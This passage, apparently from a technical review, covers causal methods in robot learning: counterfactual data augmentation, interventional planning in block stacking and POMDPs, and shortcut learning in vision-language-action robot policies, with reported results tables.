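An object that an action doesn't affect can still be the reason for the action. Braking has no effect on a traffic light, so CAIAC could turn a red light green and keep the braking. The altered recording would still correctly show what braking does to the car (P(Y | do(A))), but not what the expert would do at a green light (P(A | do(X))). In the kitchen tests, the learning algorithm avoids much of this problem because it takes each example's goal from a state that the altered recording reaches, a safeguard that plain behavior cloning lacks.

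### Results in a simulated kitchen

The first test used about 50 demonstrations of a robot arm opening a microwave and about 50 of it moving a kettle. A sliding cabinet was open in all the microwave demonstrations and closed in all the kettle ones. The researchers then tested both tasks with the cabinet closed. Every method could move the kettle. The policy trained without altered data failed to open the microwave, while the one trained with CAIAC opened it as reliably as it moved the kettle. CoDA, an earlier swapping method by Pitis and colleagues, opened the microwave about 20% of the time. It estimates the influences between all entities from a network's attention weights, which turned out to be a poor measure of influence.

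A harder test used a public set of 1,200 demonstrations, all starting from the same kitchen layout. In the test, each object not involved in the task had a 50% chance of starting in a random state:

| Task | No altered data | CoDA | CAIAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kettle | 7% | 18% | 81% |
| Microwave | 1% | 7% | 75% |
| Stove burner | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Sliding cabinet | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Light switch | 0% | 0% | 1% |
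| Hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gains on the first two tasks are very large. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute the low scores on the others to arm movements that were never recorded, which swapping objects can't supply. The demonstrations started with the microwave 60% of the time, the kettle 30% and the burner 10%, and never with any of the other three tasks.

CAIAC also needed more than the fixed recordings. The researchers chose the threshold by how well the resulting policies performed, which requires test runs. The influence score depends on the effects of random actions, which expert demonstrations seldom contain. This lack of random actions is another case of the back-door formula's positivity problem. For the kitchen tasks, the researchers added recordings of the simulated arm acting at random, but making such recordings on a physical robot could be dangerous.

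In another simulated task, an arm had to lift one of four cubes that always stood in a row during training but were scattered in the test. CAIAC again did best. In a version with two randomly placed cubes, where the training data had no misleading arrangement, CAIAC made little difference with all 20,000 training episodes but helped with a fifth of them. With the smaller set, a learned model that generated new sequences of events helped even more, though the same approach did poorly on the four scattered cubes. All these tests measured whether objects reached their goals, not collisions or spills.

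### A hidden factor that ties parts of the scene together

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, model where spurious correlations come from. In their driving example, roads are busy by day and quiet at night because of human activity that the car doesn't observe, not because of the light itself. A car can learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road and then fail on the night of a special event. Experimenting with its own driving would not reveal the mistake, because the car's actions change neither the light nor the traffic.

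They call their model a state-confounded Markov decision process. Each part i of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden factor c:

sⁱ_{t+1} ~ Pⁱ(· | s_t, a_t, c_t), with c_t ~ P^c

The robust version looks for the policy π with the best worst-case reward when the distribution of c can shift by up to a distance σ:

max_π inf_{P ∈ U^σ(P^c)} V^{π,P}(s)

V is the expected total reward, and U^σ(P^c) is the set of distributions within distance σ of the one in training. Older robust methods instead allow small, unstructured changes in how the state evolves. Such changes might make a traffic count slightly wrong, but they would not turn a quiet night into a busy one. Allowing large changes would include many situations that never occur. Ding and colleagues prove that when the hidden factor can shift far enough, in some cases the older approach loses at least T/8 in reward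 over T steps, where each step earns at most 1.

### Altering one part of the state and predicting the outcome

Since nobody observes c, their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effect of a shift:

1. Pick one part i of a stored state s at random.
2. Search a batch of other stored states for the state k with the highest ratio ‖sⁱ − s_kⁱ‖² / Σ‖s^{¬i} − s_k^{¬i}‖², where ¬i means all the other parts. This state differs greatly in part i but little in the rest.
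3. Copy part i from that state into s.
4. Use a learned transition model to predict the next state and reward, and add the result to the training data.

The policy then trains with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. CAIAC learns from fixed records, whereas RSC-SAC collects its data by acting in a simulator. However, RSC-SAC's alteration step uses only stored data.

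In the Lift task, an arm has to lift a cube that, during training, is always green on the left half of the table and red on the right. For example, a stored state might have a green cube 5 centimeters left of the middle, and the algorithm must change its color. A red cube 3 centimeters right of the middle is 8 centimeters away, so with colors coded as 0 and 1, its ratio is 1/64. The ratio is 1/400 for a red cube 15 centimeters right of the middle and zero for another green cube. The algorithm copies the color of the nearer red cube, which produces a red cube on the left.

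CAIAC copies the outcome for a swapped object from another recording, but RSC-SAC has to predict it, and an ordinary network may have learned the same false link between color and position. The transition model therefore includes a causal graph, a matrix of zeros and ones that determines which parts of the state and action can influence each prediction. The network learns this graph by minimizing its prediction error plus a penalty for each connection, which tends to remove unnecessary inputs. In Lift, the model without the graph generated cubes of both colors, but their movements no longer matched the recorded range of positions. With the graph, both the mix of colors and the positions were right. However, a graph with few connections isn't necessarily the causal one, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues object.

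### Results when the links reverse

Ding and colleagues built eight simulated tasks and reported rewards, not success rates. A reward of 1 is what ordinary SAC earned in training conditions. These are six of the tasks:

| Task | Change in the test | SAC, training conditions | SAC, changed | RSC-SAC, training conditions | RSC-SAC, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | Red cubes on the left, green on the right | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
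| Brightness | Busy roads at night, empty ones by day | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian ignores the traffic light | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | The other car slows down to block the road, instead of speeding up | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on opposite sides | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Door | Handle high when the door is near, low when it is far | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

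RSC-SAC lost little or nothing in training conditions and did much better after most of the changes. The other baselines included policies trained with random noise or with deliberately misleading observations, and MoCoDA, a successor to CoDA. None of the baselines scored above 0.61 on the changed Lift task or 0.56 on Brightness. MoCoDA had to use an approximate causal graph and scored only 0.79 on Lift in training conditions.

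The researchers also removed one component at a time and measured the reward in changed conditions:

| Version | Behavior | Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| No causal graph | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| No transition model, so recorded outcomes stay | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| No altered states | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Altering the scene without the causal graph scored lower than not altering it at all, which suggests that a false outcome can do more harm than a missing example. But the Behavior scores vary by more than 0.2 either way, so the order of the incomplete versions is uncertain. The policy worked well when 20% to 70% of the data was altered, but got much worse above 80% in both conditions.

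Armengol Urpí and colleagues tried this approach on their four-cube task, where it did badly. That result is weak evidence against the original method, because they had no public code to work from and their version replaced the learned causal graph with a transformer.

The Crossing task includes a pedestrian who walks out against the light, which makes it the task most relevant to safety. But a normalized reward doesn't show whether the car hit anyone. Ding and colleagues also ran their tests only with states given as short lists of numbers, not camera images.

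### How this differs from ordinary augmentation

Ordinary augmentation crops, blurs or recolors a training image and keeps the recorded action. This makes the causal assumption that the change doesn't affect which action is right. The assumption holds for many of the changes that make robot policies fail. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, trained a simulated two-armed robot that passed a cube from one arm to the other in 96% of trials. Across 22 changes to lighting, background and clutter, its average success rate fell to 30%. Correcting these failures doesn't require a causal graph, because the right action is the same in every altered image.

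Recoloring fails when color determines the right action, as when a robot has to stack blocks in a certain color order. Swapping objects, unlike recoloring, changes the physical arrangement, and which objects can be swapped depends on the moment. A cup can be swapped while the gripper is elsewhere, but not while the gripper holds it. CAIAC automatically determines which objects can be swapped at a given moment. If an engineer already knows that the cabinet never matters, randomizing its state in the data would have the same effect.

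In *RoCoDA*, Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of augmentation on simulated tasks with camera images. Their method starts a new phase of the task whenever the gripper opens or closes, assigns each phase a causal graph, swaps the independent objects and renders the new scene in a simulator. On a task of stacking three blocks, adding swaps to a method that moves objects and adjusts the robot's path raised success from 58.7% to 69.3%. The gain was larger with 200 demonstrations (from 10% to 30%) than with 1,000 (from 63% to 70%).

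On simpler tasks, swaps added little. They raised success at putting a pod into a coffee machine from 45% to 47%. When a robot had to pick up a can among unfamiliar objects, plain cloning succeeded 22.3% of the time, and random color changes raised this to 81.3%. Moving objects and adjusting the path reached 99.0% without swaps and 99.3% with them. CoDA reached only 7.3%, so bad swaps can be worse than no augmentation.

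### Tests on physical robots

CAIAC, RSC-SAC and RoCoDA ran only in simulation, but related methods have since run on physical robots. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied two-armed robots, where timing can create the misleading link. If the demonstrator always moves the left arm first, the policy may learn that the right arm has to wait for it. In four public datasets, 37% of the 716 tasks allowed the arms' timing to change, but only 3.4% of those tasks had demonstrations with more than one timing. As with the cup and bowl, more demonstrations with the same timing can't show whether the task requires that order or it is only the demonstrator's habit.

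The CTR method cuts each arm's recording into segments and shifts them in time. It then makes new camera images by pasting in the arms and objects as they looked at the shifted times. The segments keep their recorded timing where one arm really depends on the other, such as when a drawer must be open before something goes in. Knowledge of these dependencies comes from outside the recordings, through a program that the language model GPT-6 Astra writes for each task.

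On a real letter-sorting task, policies trained on narrow sets of schedules succeeded in 90% to 92% of trials from the usual starting position. The researchers then ran 50 trials from each of six starting positions, with one arm or the other further along. In the worst position, these policies succeeded in 0% to 36% of trials. Training on a mixture of schedules raised this to 56%, and CTR raised it to 76%. In a separate test, pausing one arm for 4 seconds delayed the other by 2.56 seconds when the training data had both arms starting together, and by 0.25 seconds with CTR.

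Hu and colleagues also checked whether CTR had made the arms too independent. In two tests on real robots, the CTR policy violated the task's constraints in 0% and 4% of trials, compared with 98% and 36% for policies trained on narrow schedules. Counting violations separates one kind of wrong action from ordinary task failure, although a violation doesn't always cause damage.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Static In, Dynamic Out*, altered the action as well as the scene so that a robot trained on stationary objects could grasp moving ones. They changed the object's recorded position and shifted the hand's path by the same amount, to keep their relative position the same. During use, a second program predicts where the object will be. On real robots, the method succeeded in 55% of trials with a capsule moving along one axis, compared with 35% for the best alternative, and in 60% with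 a peach on a swaying tree, compared with 45%. With 20 trials each, that is four and three extra successes. On a stationary peach, it did worse than the best alternative (75% compared with 90%). It also doesn't check the shifted path for obstacles, so the arm could hit something in a cluttered scene.

An alternative approach removes harmful demonstrations from the training data without generating new ones. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents the method that improved the book-pulling robot described earlier. The method estimates how the policy's average result would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. To do this, it runs the policy, scores each run as a success or failure, and calculates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those runs.

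CUPID can't create an impossible scene, but it works only if the data contain exceptions to the misleading pattern. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports such exceptions in its bookshelf data, where each way of pulling out the book occurred more often with one background color, but not only with that color. If the cup stands next to the bowl in every demonstration, removing some demonstrations leaves the link intact. CUPID also has to observe the policy's failures, including falling books, before it can correct them.

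## Planning with interventional queries on physical robots

A robot with a model of the scene can estimate P(Y | do(A)) before it moves, instead of learning from its failures. For example, it can estimate the chance that a given placement will topple a stack. Cannizzaro's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, describes two systems that make such estimates while the robot is working. One stacks blocks, and the other plans routes where a hidden influence affects both the robot's choices and their results.

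### A causal model of a block tower

The stacking robot is a Toyota Human Support Robot, a domestic service robot that adds 7.5 cm cubes to a tower. Its model has these variables at each step k:

- Sₖ, the true state of the tower, including the position, orientation, size and mass of every block;
- Zₖ, the block positions that the camera system reports;
- Aₖ, the point on the top block where the robot intends to put the next one;
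- W_Z and W_A, the errors in seeing and in placing.

Two equations connect them:

Zₖ = Sₖ + W_Z,ₖ

Sₖ = f(Sₖ₋₁, Aₖ, W_A,ₖ)

The function f is the PyBullet physics engine, which computes how the blocks move after the robot lets go. Cannizzaro wrote the model in Pyro, a programming language in which programs can draw random values and infer unknown quantities from observed ones.

To measure the errors, the researchers compared the reported and true positions of 750 blocks in Gazebo, a separate and more detailed robot simulator, and made 250 test placements there. The average standard deviation was 0.47 cm for the camera and 1.57 cm for placement.

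### Simulating a placement before making it

The robot chooses a position as follows:

1. Observe the tower and hold that snapshot fixed during the calculation.
2. Lay a grid of 5 × 5 candidate positions over the top block.
3. For each candidate a, apply do(A = a) in the model. Run the physics 50 times for about two seconds each, with random errors in the block positions and the placement.
4. Take the share of runs in which the tower stays up as the estimate of P(stable | do(a), z), where z is the snapshot.
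5. Discard candidates below 80%, and place the block at the average position of the rest.

A simplified example with movement in only one direction shows why the center isn't always best. Suppose the middle block sits 3 cm to the right of the bottom one. The tower stands if the top block's center is over the middle block and the joint center of the upper two blocks is over the bottom block. Ignoring camera error and using the 1.57 cm placement error gives:

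| Target, measured from the middle block's center | Placement errors that leave the tower standing | P(stable given do(a)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 cm left | 0.75 cm left to 4.5 cm right | 68% |
| 1.5 cm left | 2.25 cm left to 3 cm right | 90% |
| Center | 3.75 cm left to 1.5 cm right | 82% |
| 1.5 cm right | 5.25 cm left to 0 | 50% |
| 3 cm right | 6.75 cm left to 1.5 cm left | 17% |

Only the center and the position 1.5 cm to its left pass the 80% threshold. The robot aims halfway between them, where the tower would stand 90% of the time.

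Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, so a position with a true probability of 75% would pass the threshold about one time in four. Averaging the accepted positions reduces the effect of such mistakes, provided the stable positions form a single region without gaps or dents.

### Predicted and actual outcomes

Cannizzaro first tested whether the model could predict the stability of 1,000 random three-block towers in Gazebo. It was right for 88.6% of them. Of the towers it classified as stable, 95.5% stood, and it correctly classified 86.8% of the towers that stood. These rates imply that about 340 towers fell and that the model had misclassified about 27 of them as stable. In *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) explain that this kind of mistake matters most because, for example, boxes could fall on people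 nearby. The accuracy may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the classification cutoff using the same 1,000 towers.

For the placement test, the simulated robot added a third block to each of 50 random two-block towers, with ten attempts per tower. The baseline always aimed at the center of the top block.

| Test | Model-based choice | Center of the top block |
| --- | --- | --- |
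| Simulation, with placement error | 471 of 500 (94.2%) | 372 of 500 (74.4%) |
| Simulation, without placement error | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Physical robot | 4 of 5 | Not tested |

Failure here means that the tower fell, so the simulated test does show a lower rate of a potentially unsafe outcome, with 29 falls instead of 128. However, a supervising program restarted trials that failed for reasons outside the test, such as faults in driving or motion planning, so the figures don't cover every way the robot could do damage.

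In the hardware trials, the robot started with a single block and added two, without retuning. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 96%, and without a baseline, the trials can't show that the model reduced falls on the real robot. Cannizzaro presents them as a qualitative demonstration.

The error model is also crude. Placement errors had standard deviations of 1.79 and 2.77 cm in the two horizontal directions but only 0.15 cm vertically, so averaging all three understates the horizontal error. If the errors were normally distributed with these standard deviations, about a fifth of blocks aimed at the center would land with their own center past the edge. Only 5.8% of the model-based placements failed, so most errors were probably small and a few very large. A robot that has to limit rare accidents would need a better description of those large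 errors.

### What an ordinary physics simulator would give

In this task, the do-operator doesn't change the answer. The robot chooses its action from the camera snapshot z, so the only back-door path from the action to the new tower runs through z. Conditioning on z blocks that path, and the second rule of do-calculus gives

P(stable | do(a), z) = P(stable | a, z)

A non-causal program that ran the same physics with the same random errors would therefore choose the same positions. Cannizzaro says that the do-operator here represents a deliberate choice and doesn't remove confounding, and that conditioning could in principle be used instead.

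The results support simulating the physics over always aiming at the center. The advantage was larger without placement error (30 percentage points) than with it (19.8), so most of the advantage probably comes from simulating the physics rather than from allowing for placement error, though the test did not include a version that simulated the physics but ignored the errors.

A structural causal model helps answer questions about why a particular tower fell. Cannizzaro later extended the model to infer the placement error in a recorded attempt, set it to zero and rerun the physics, which shows whether the tower would have stood without the error. An ordinary forward simulation doesn't answer this counterfactual question unless someone adds the step that infers the error. The thesis demonstrates such explanations on a robot, but a planned study of whether they match people's judgments did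 not take place.

The model needs no demonstrations, and adapting it to new block sizes or weights only requires entering new values. By contrast, an earlier block-stacking system by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro learned its probabilities from simulations beforehand and needed retraining when the task changed. However, the model does require someone to supply the blocks' properties, attach visual markers to the blocks and measure the errors. The robot also observes the tower from a fixed viewpoint, because the camera error changes with the viewing angle.

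Each decision takes up to 25 × 50 = 1,250 simulated runs, or about 43 minutes of simulated time if every tower stands. PyBullet runs faster than real time, and Cannizzaro doesn't consider simulation time a major bottleneck for rigid blocks. Soft objects or liquids would take longer to simulate. If someone bumps the tower during the calculation, the result will be based on the tower's state before the bump.

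Testing the model in Gazebo also misses some errors. If PyBullet and Gazebo both misrepresent friction in the same way, their results can agree and still differ from reality.

### Route planning near a hidden magnet

The do-operator does change the answer in the route-planning system. *CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot can't fully observe the state of the world. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. To choose an action, the planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and observations.

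The test is a simulated grid, three cells wide and four long, with a wall in the middle. The short route to the goal passes an electromagnet, and the long route goes around the other side of the wall. On every move, the robot has a 5% chance of drifting to each side. In the cell beside the magnet, there is also a 20% chance that its heading estimate is off by 90 degrees, so it moves sideways when it tries to go up to the goal. The robot has no sensor for this error.

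In the recordings, the robot often reacted to the magnet by reflex, so the error influenced its choice of action as well as its movement:

| Direction error | How often it occurs | Robot chooses "up" | Share of all "up" choices | "Up" takes it to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 5% | 19% | 90% |
| 90 degrees either way | 20% | 85% | 81% | 0% |

Going up therefore looks much worse in the recordings than it is:

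- P(goal | up) = 0.19 × 90% = 17%
- P(goal | do(up)) = 0.80 × 90% = 72%

A planner that uses the recorded rate will usually take the long route. Cannizzaro argues that real robots can have similar problems when wind disturbs a drone or when a collision-avoidance program overrides the planner for reasons the planner can't observe.

CAR-DESPOT is a version of the planner AR-DESPOT that uses interventional probabilities when it simulates a move. The researchers supply the causal graph and learn the probabilities from 800,000 simulated records that include the direction error. In practice, a survey team with extra sensors would have to collect such records before the robot worked alone. With the learned model, averaging over the recorded errors (back-door adjustment) gave an estimate of 72.3% for P(goal | do(up)).

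### Collisions with and without the correction

The baseline was the same planner with recorded rates in place of interventional ones. Each planner made 100 runs with the learned model:

| | Interventional planner | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | 53 | 42 |
| Collided | 47 | 54 |
| Ran out of steps | 0 | 4 |
| Average reward, with standard error | 21.9 ± 9.2 | 0.7 ± 7.7 |

The interventional planner took the short route every time, as it should. But nearly half of its runs still ended in a collision, and the drop in collisions is small enough to be due to chance. When the planners used the true probabilities instead of learned ones, their average rewards were 15.5 and 10.8, a difference well within the error.

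Under the grid's rules, a robot reaches the goal about 62% of the time on the short route and 56% on the long one, so choosing the better route improves its chances only slightly. Correcting the 17% estimate therefore changes the choice of route much more than it changes the risk. There was no hardware test.

A physics simulator that included the magnet and let the planner set the action would also give 72%, without any causal terminology. The bias arises when a planner learns from records of a robot's reflexes and leaves out what triggered them. Choosing moves at random during the survey would also avoid the bias, but it would cause some collisions.

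The planner ran on a desktop computer and had 150 seconds to compute each move on a 12-cell grid. Cannizzaro and Kunze call this prohibitively long for a robot operating in real time.

They also point out that interventional probabilities don't always lead to the best policy, because a robot's reflex can be useful evidence. Suppose the robot can notice its reflex before acting on it. In 74% of cases, the reflex is to go left or right. The robot's sense of direction is then almost certainly correct, and going up works 88% of the time. If the reflex is to go up, its sense of direction is probably wrong, and going up works only 17% of the time, while choosing "right" takes the robot up 36% of the time. Using the reflex this way raises the overall chance of reaching the goal on that move from 72% to 76%.

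This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues' argument that a robot shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence. The deliberate choice carries no information about the magnet, but the reflex does, because the magnet influenced it. Cannizzaro leaves this kind of planning to future work.

### Planning when the conditions themselves are uncertain

CAR-DESPOT assumes that the probabilities from the survey still hold when the robot works alone. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, drop this assumption. They split the state into variables, each with its own mechanism, and represent a distribution shift as an intervention that changes some of these mechanisms. A domain is the environment under a particular shift, or under none.

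Their interventions replace some values of a variable with others at fixed rates. In the hospital corridor, for example, a new floor polish might cause slips in 20% of the runs that would otherwise have gone well. The slip rate for slow driving would then rise from 1% to 20.8% on dry floors and from 10% to 28% on wet ones. The frequency of wet floors would stay the same.

If the robot knows which shift has occurred, it can put the new rates into its model and plan as usual. If not, it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over states s and shifts σ. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

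b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o′) / P(o′ | a, b) × Σ_s b(s, σ) Π_i T_i(v_i | a, pa(v_i); σ)

T_i is the probability that variable i takes the new value v_i, given the action and the variable's direct causes pa(v_i). O is 1 if the new state fits the observation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by P(o′ | a, b) makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the robot can't tell whether the floor is wet, and there is a 20% chance that the cleaners have used the new polish. It drives slowly and slips:

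| Polish | Floor | Belief before | Chance of a slip | Product | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Dry | 56% | 1% | 0.56% | 7% |
| Old | Wet | 24% | 10% | 2.40% | 32% |
| New | Dry | 14% | 20.8% | 2.91% | 39% |
| New | Wet | 6% | 28% | 1.68% | 22% |

The products add up to 7.55%, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of the new polish has risen from 20% to 61%, and the probability of a wet floor from 30% to 54%.

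The floor's condition and the polish were independent before the slip but are no longer. If a cleaner now reports that the floor is dry, the probability of the new polish rises to 84%, and if the cleaner reports that it is wet, the probability falls to 41%. Keeping separate beliefs about the floor and the polish would lose this connection. The joint belief also gives a 17.5% chance of slipping on another slow run over the same floor, whereas a robot whose model left out a change of polish would estimate 8.3%.

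Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function, which gives the best expected reward for each belief, stays piecewise linear and convex. Suppose driving down the corridor is worth 10 points with the old polish and −10 with the new one, and a detour is worth 4 either way. If p is the probability of the new polish, the value is

V(p) = max(10 − 20p, 4)

Each plan's expected payoff is a straight line in p, and the value function is the maximum of these lines. It falls until p = 0.3, where the detour becomes the better plan, and is flat afterwards. The robot should therefore use the corridor before the slip, when p is 0.2, and take the detour after it, when p is 0.61. Longer plans work the same way, with one payoff for each combination of state and domain. Standard POMDP algorithms still apply because they store plans as lists of such payoffs.

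With a fixed list of possible shifts and a probability for each, the shift is another hidden part of the state, so an ordinary POMDP that included the type of polish would produce the same beliefs and plans. The causal model provides a compact way to describe possible changes, since an engineer can alter the slip mechanism and leave the other mechanisms alone.

Someone still has to list the possible shifts and assign their probabilities, and the robot can never assign any probability to an unlisted shift. More states and domains also make planning slower, even though the value function keeps its shape. The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence about accidents.

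### A heating and cooling system that experiments as it runs

In all these systems, people supply the causal graph. *POLICYGRID* (Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz, 2026), a two-page student abstract from the AI conference AAAI, instead describes an agent that learns its graph by treating each action as both a decision and an experiment. The abstract reports tests in "live deployments" and presents the system as a method for embodied agents, including robots, but the system controls a building's heating, cooling and air, not a moving robot.

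The method comes from Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz (2025), in *GRID*. The basic version has five variables: temperature, humidity, air quality, energy use and satisfaction. Satisfaction is a score calculated from a standard comfort formula. A statistical test, a neural network and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo each propose arrows between the variables. The system first tests the arrows on which they disagree. It changes a supposed cause, within limits such as 18 to 30 °C for temperature, and checks how far the supposed effect moves from its earlier level:

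effect size = |average after − average before| / standard deviation before

The robot keeps an arrow in its causal graph if the intervention's effect is large enough across repeated trials. A before-and-after comparison gives weaker evidence than choosing at random when to intervene, because the weather or the number of people in the room may change at the same time as the intervention.

*GRID* reports a headline F1 score of 0.89 for graph recovery, measured on a recorded dataset of building energy use. In a week-long test in a real office, the score was 1.00. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the system finds, and a perfect score is 1.

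The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined the correct graph themselves. In the simpler version of that graph, six arrows connect temperature, humidity and air quality to energy use and satisfaction. The system's rules forbid arrows out of energy use and satisfaction. To match the graph, the system only has to accept every allowed arrow from a room condition to an outcome and reject any between room conditions. Several simpler methods made only two errors in the office. In the largest simulated building, GRID made 13 errors and the best alternative made 17.

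The other main claim is that the system has 2.8 times better "multi-objective performance" than correlation-based controllers, where the objectives are low energy use and comfortable rooms. The abstract plots this trade-off only for the large simulated building. There, the system did better than a correlation-based controller, a controller following the industry body ASHRAE, and a version of itself without a causal graph.

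The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests that the graph helped despite its 13 errors. Ehsan and colleagues say the policies also worked in the physical building without retraining, but the abstract gives no separate energy or comfort figures for the building. It reports risk scores for the test interventions, but no count of harmful events. Comfort violations are the clearest measure of bad outcomes, but a room can be uncomfortable without being unsafe.

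## General-purpose robot policies that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, without the named variables that the stacking robot and the building controller used, such as a block's position or a room's temperature. Developers train these models on large collections of recordings so that one policy can carry out many tasks.

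In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three general-purpose policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went for a can of coke instead. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), which combines more than a million recorded episodes from many projects. The spoon and coke tasks came from different projects within it.

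The researchers then reproduced the fault on a real arm. They fine-tuned π₀, the policy from Zhao and colleagues' table-height test, on 40 demonstrations. Half were filmed from the left and showed the robot putting a bag of tissues on a plate, and half were filmed from the right and showed it putting a bag of snacks there. Both bags were always on the table. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the robot often fetched the bag paired with that camera in the demonstrations, and it completed the instructed task in only 20% of trials.

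Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three VLA models without instructions on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1% of trials, down from 97.1% with instructions, and π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, succeeded in 51.7%, down from 96.9%. Both success rates fell to about 10% in the one group of tasks that share a single scene. In the other groups, the scene alone is usually enough to identify the task. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

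A policy can therefore score high on a benchmark while barely using its instructions. When Fang and colleagues gave π₀.₅ new instructions in the old scenes, it completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For one group of new instructions, they also removed the original task's object from the scene, which raised the three models' average success rate from 20% to 40%.

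### How merging datasets links scenes to tasks

Xing and colleagues attribute the problem to how OXE was assembled. Each project filmed a few tasks in its own laboratory with its own cameras, and most of the 27 sub-datasets they examined contain fewer than ten tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. A policy that recognizes the laboratory can therefore narrow down the task considerably.

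They measure this link for a simple case. Let u be a factor that matters to the task, such as the instruction, and v one that doesn't, such as the camera angle. Half the data come from each of two sub-datasets, which have no values of u or v in common. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. The measure is normalized mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. The derivation takes three steps:

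1. Specifying u takes one bit for the sub-dataset, plus the bits needed within it. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and the same holds for v.
2. Knowing u reveals the sub-dataset and nothing more about v, so I(u, v) = 1 bit.
3. Let C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the total variety inside the sub-datasets. Then Ī = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

With one task and one camera angle in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera angle fully determines the task. With two equally common tasks and two equally common angles in each, C is 4 bits and Ī is 0.5. Reducing Ī to 0.1 would require a C of 36 bits, which corresponds to 512 equally common tasks and 512 equally common angles in each sub-dataset.

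Added variety makes the link a smaller share of the total information, but the mutual information itself stays at one bit because the camera still indicates which half of the tasks to expect. Only shared values can reduce it. If both cameras also film a third task that makes up half of each camera's recordings, the mutual information falls to 0.5 bits and Ī falls from 1 to 0.4.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on Ī for overlapping sub-datasets, but it is wrong as stated because it counts a value as shared however rarely one side uses it. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two angles. In one, the first task and the first angle each appear 99% of the time, and in the other, the second task and the second angle each do. The stated limit is 0, but the true value is 0.86. Adding a few recordings from the other camera would therefore leave most of the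 link between task and angle in place.

In a causal graph, the sub-dataset is a confounder, with arrows to both the camera angle and the instruction. Giving the policy the instruction blocks the path from camera to action that runs through the sub-dataset. As with the brake light, the remaining problem is missing data. Nobody recorded the snack-bag instruction with the left camera, so a rule based on the instruction and a rule based on the camera fit the data equally well.

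In OXE, images from different sub-datasets differ more than their instructions do, and Xing and colleagues suggest that this is why networks tend to rely on the camera angle. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, the first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its input and the action. Doubling the distance between the input values for two camera angles doubles that covariance, so the model learns to use the camera angle sooner.

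### Crossing cameras with tasks

To test this account, Xing and colleagues trained policies on LIBERO tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. In training, each of two ranges of camera angles always appeared with its own set of bowl positions and instructions. They then tested the policies on the same tasks with the camera ranges swapped. This intervention on the policy's input distinguishes a policy that follows the instruction from one that follows the camera angle, because the two would look identical on the original pairs.

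The experiments used π₀, a smaller VLA model called MiniVLA, and a policy without language input. Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised all three from zero success on the crossed pairs to some success. The policies stopped attempting the wrong task before they became good at the right one. Adding more bowl positions helped the two models with language input but not the third, which had no instruction to rely on instead of the camera angle.

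Adding more camera angles can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of angles from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on the crossed pairs dropped to zero. The measure above, Ī, also worsens. For ten equally common tasks, it rises from 0.46 when the tasks are split between two fixed angles to 1 when each task has its own.

On the real arm, they tried two remedies. In one, they recorded a third task, putting paper in a basket, from both cameras. In the other, an image-generation model redrew each recording from the opposite camera's position. People then watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the camera's task, 0.5 if its intention was unclear, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task:

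| Training data | Success with swapped cameras | Average shortcut score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third task from both cameras | 75% | 0 |
| With generated views | 55% | 0.15 |

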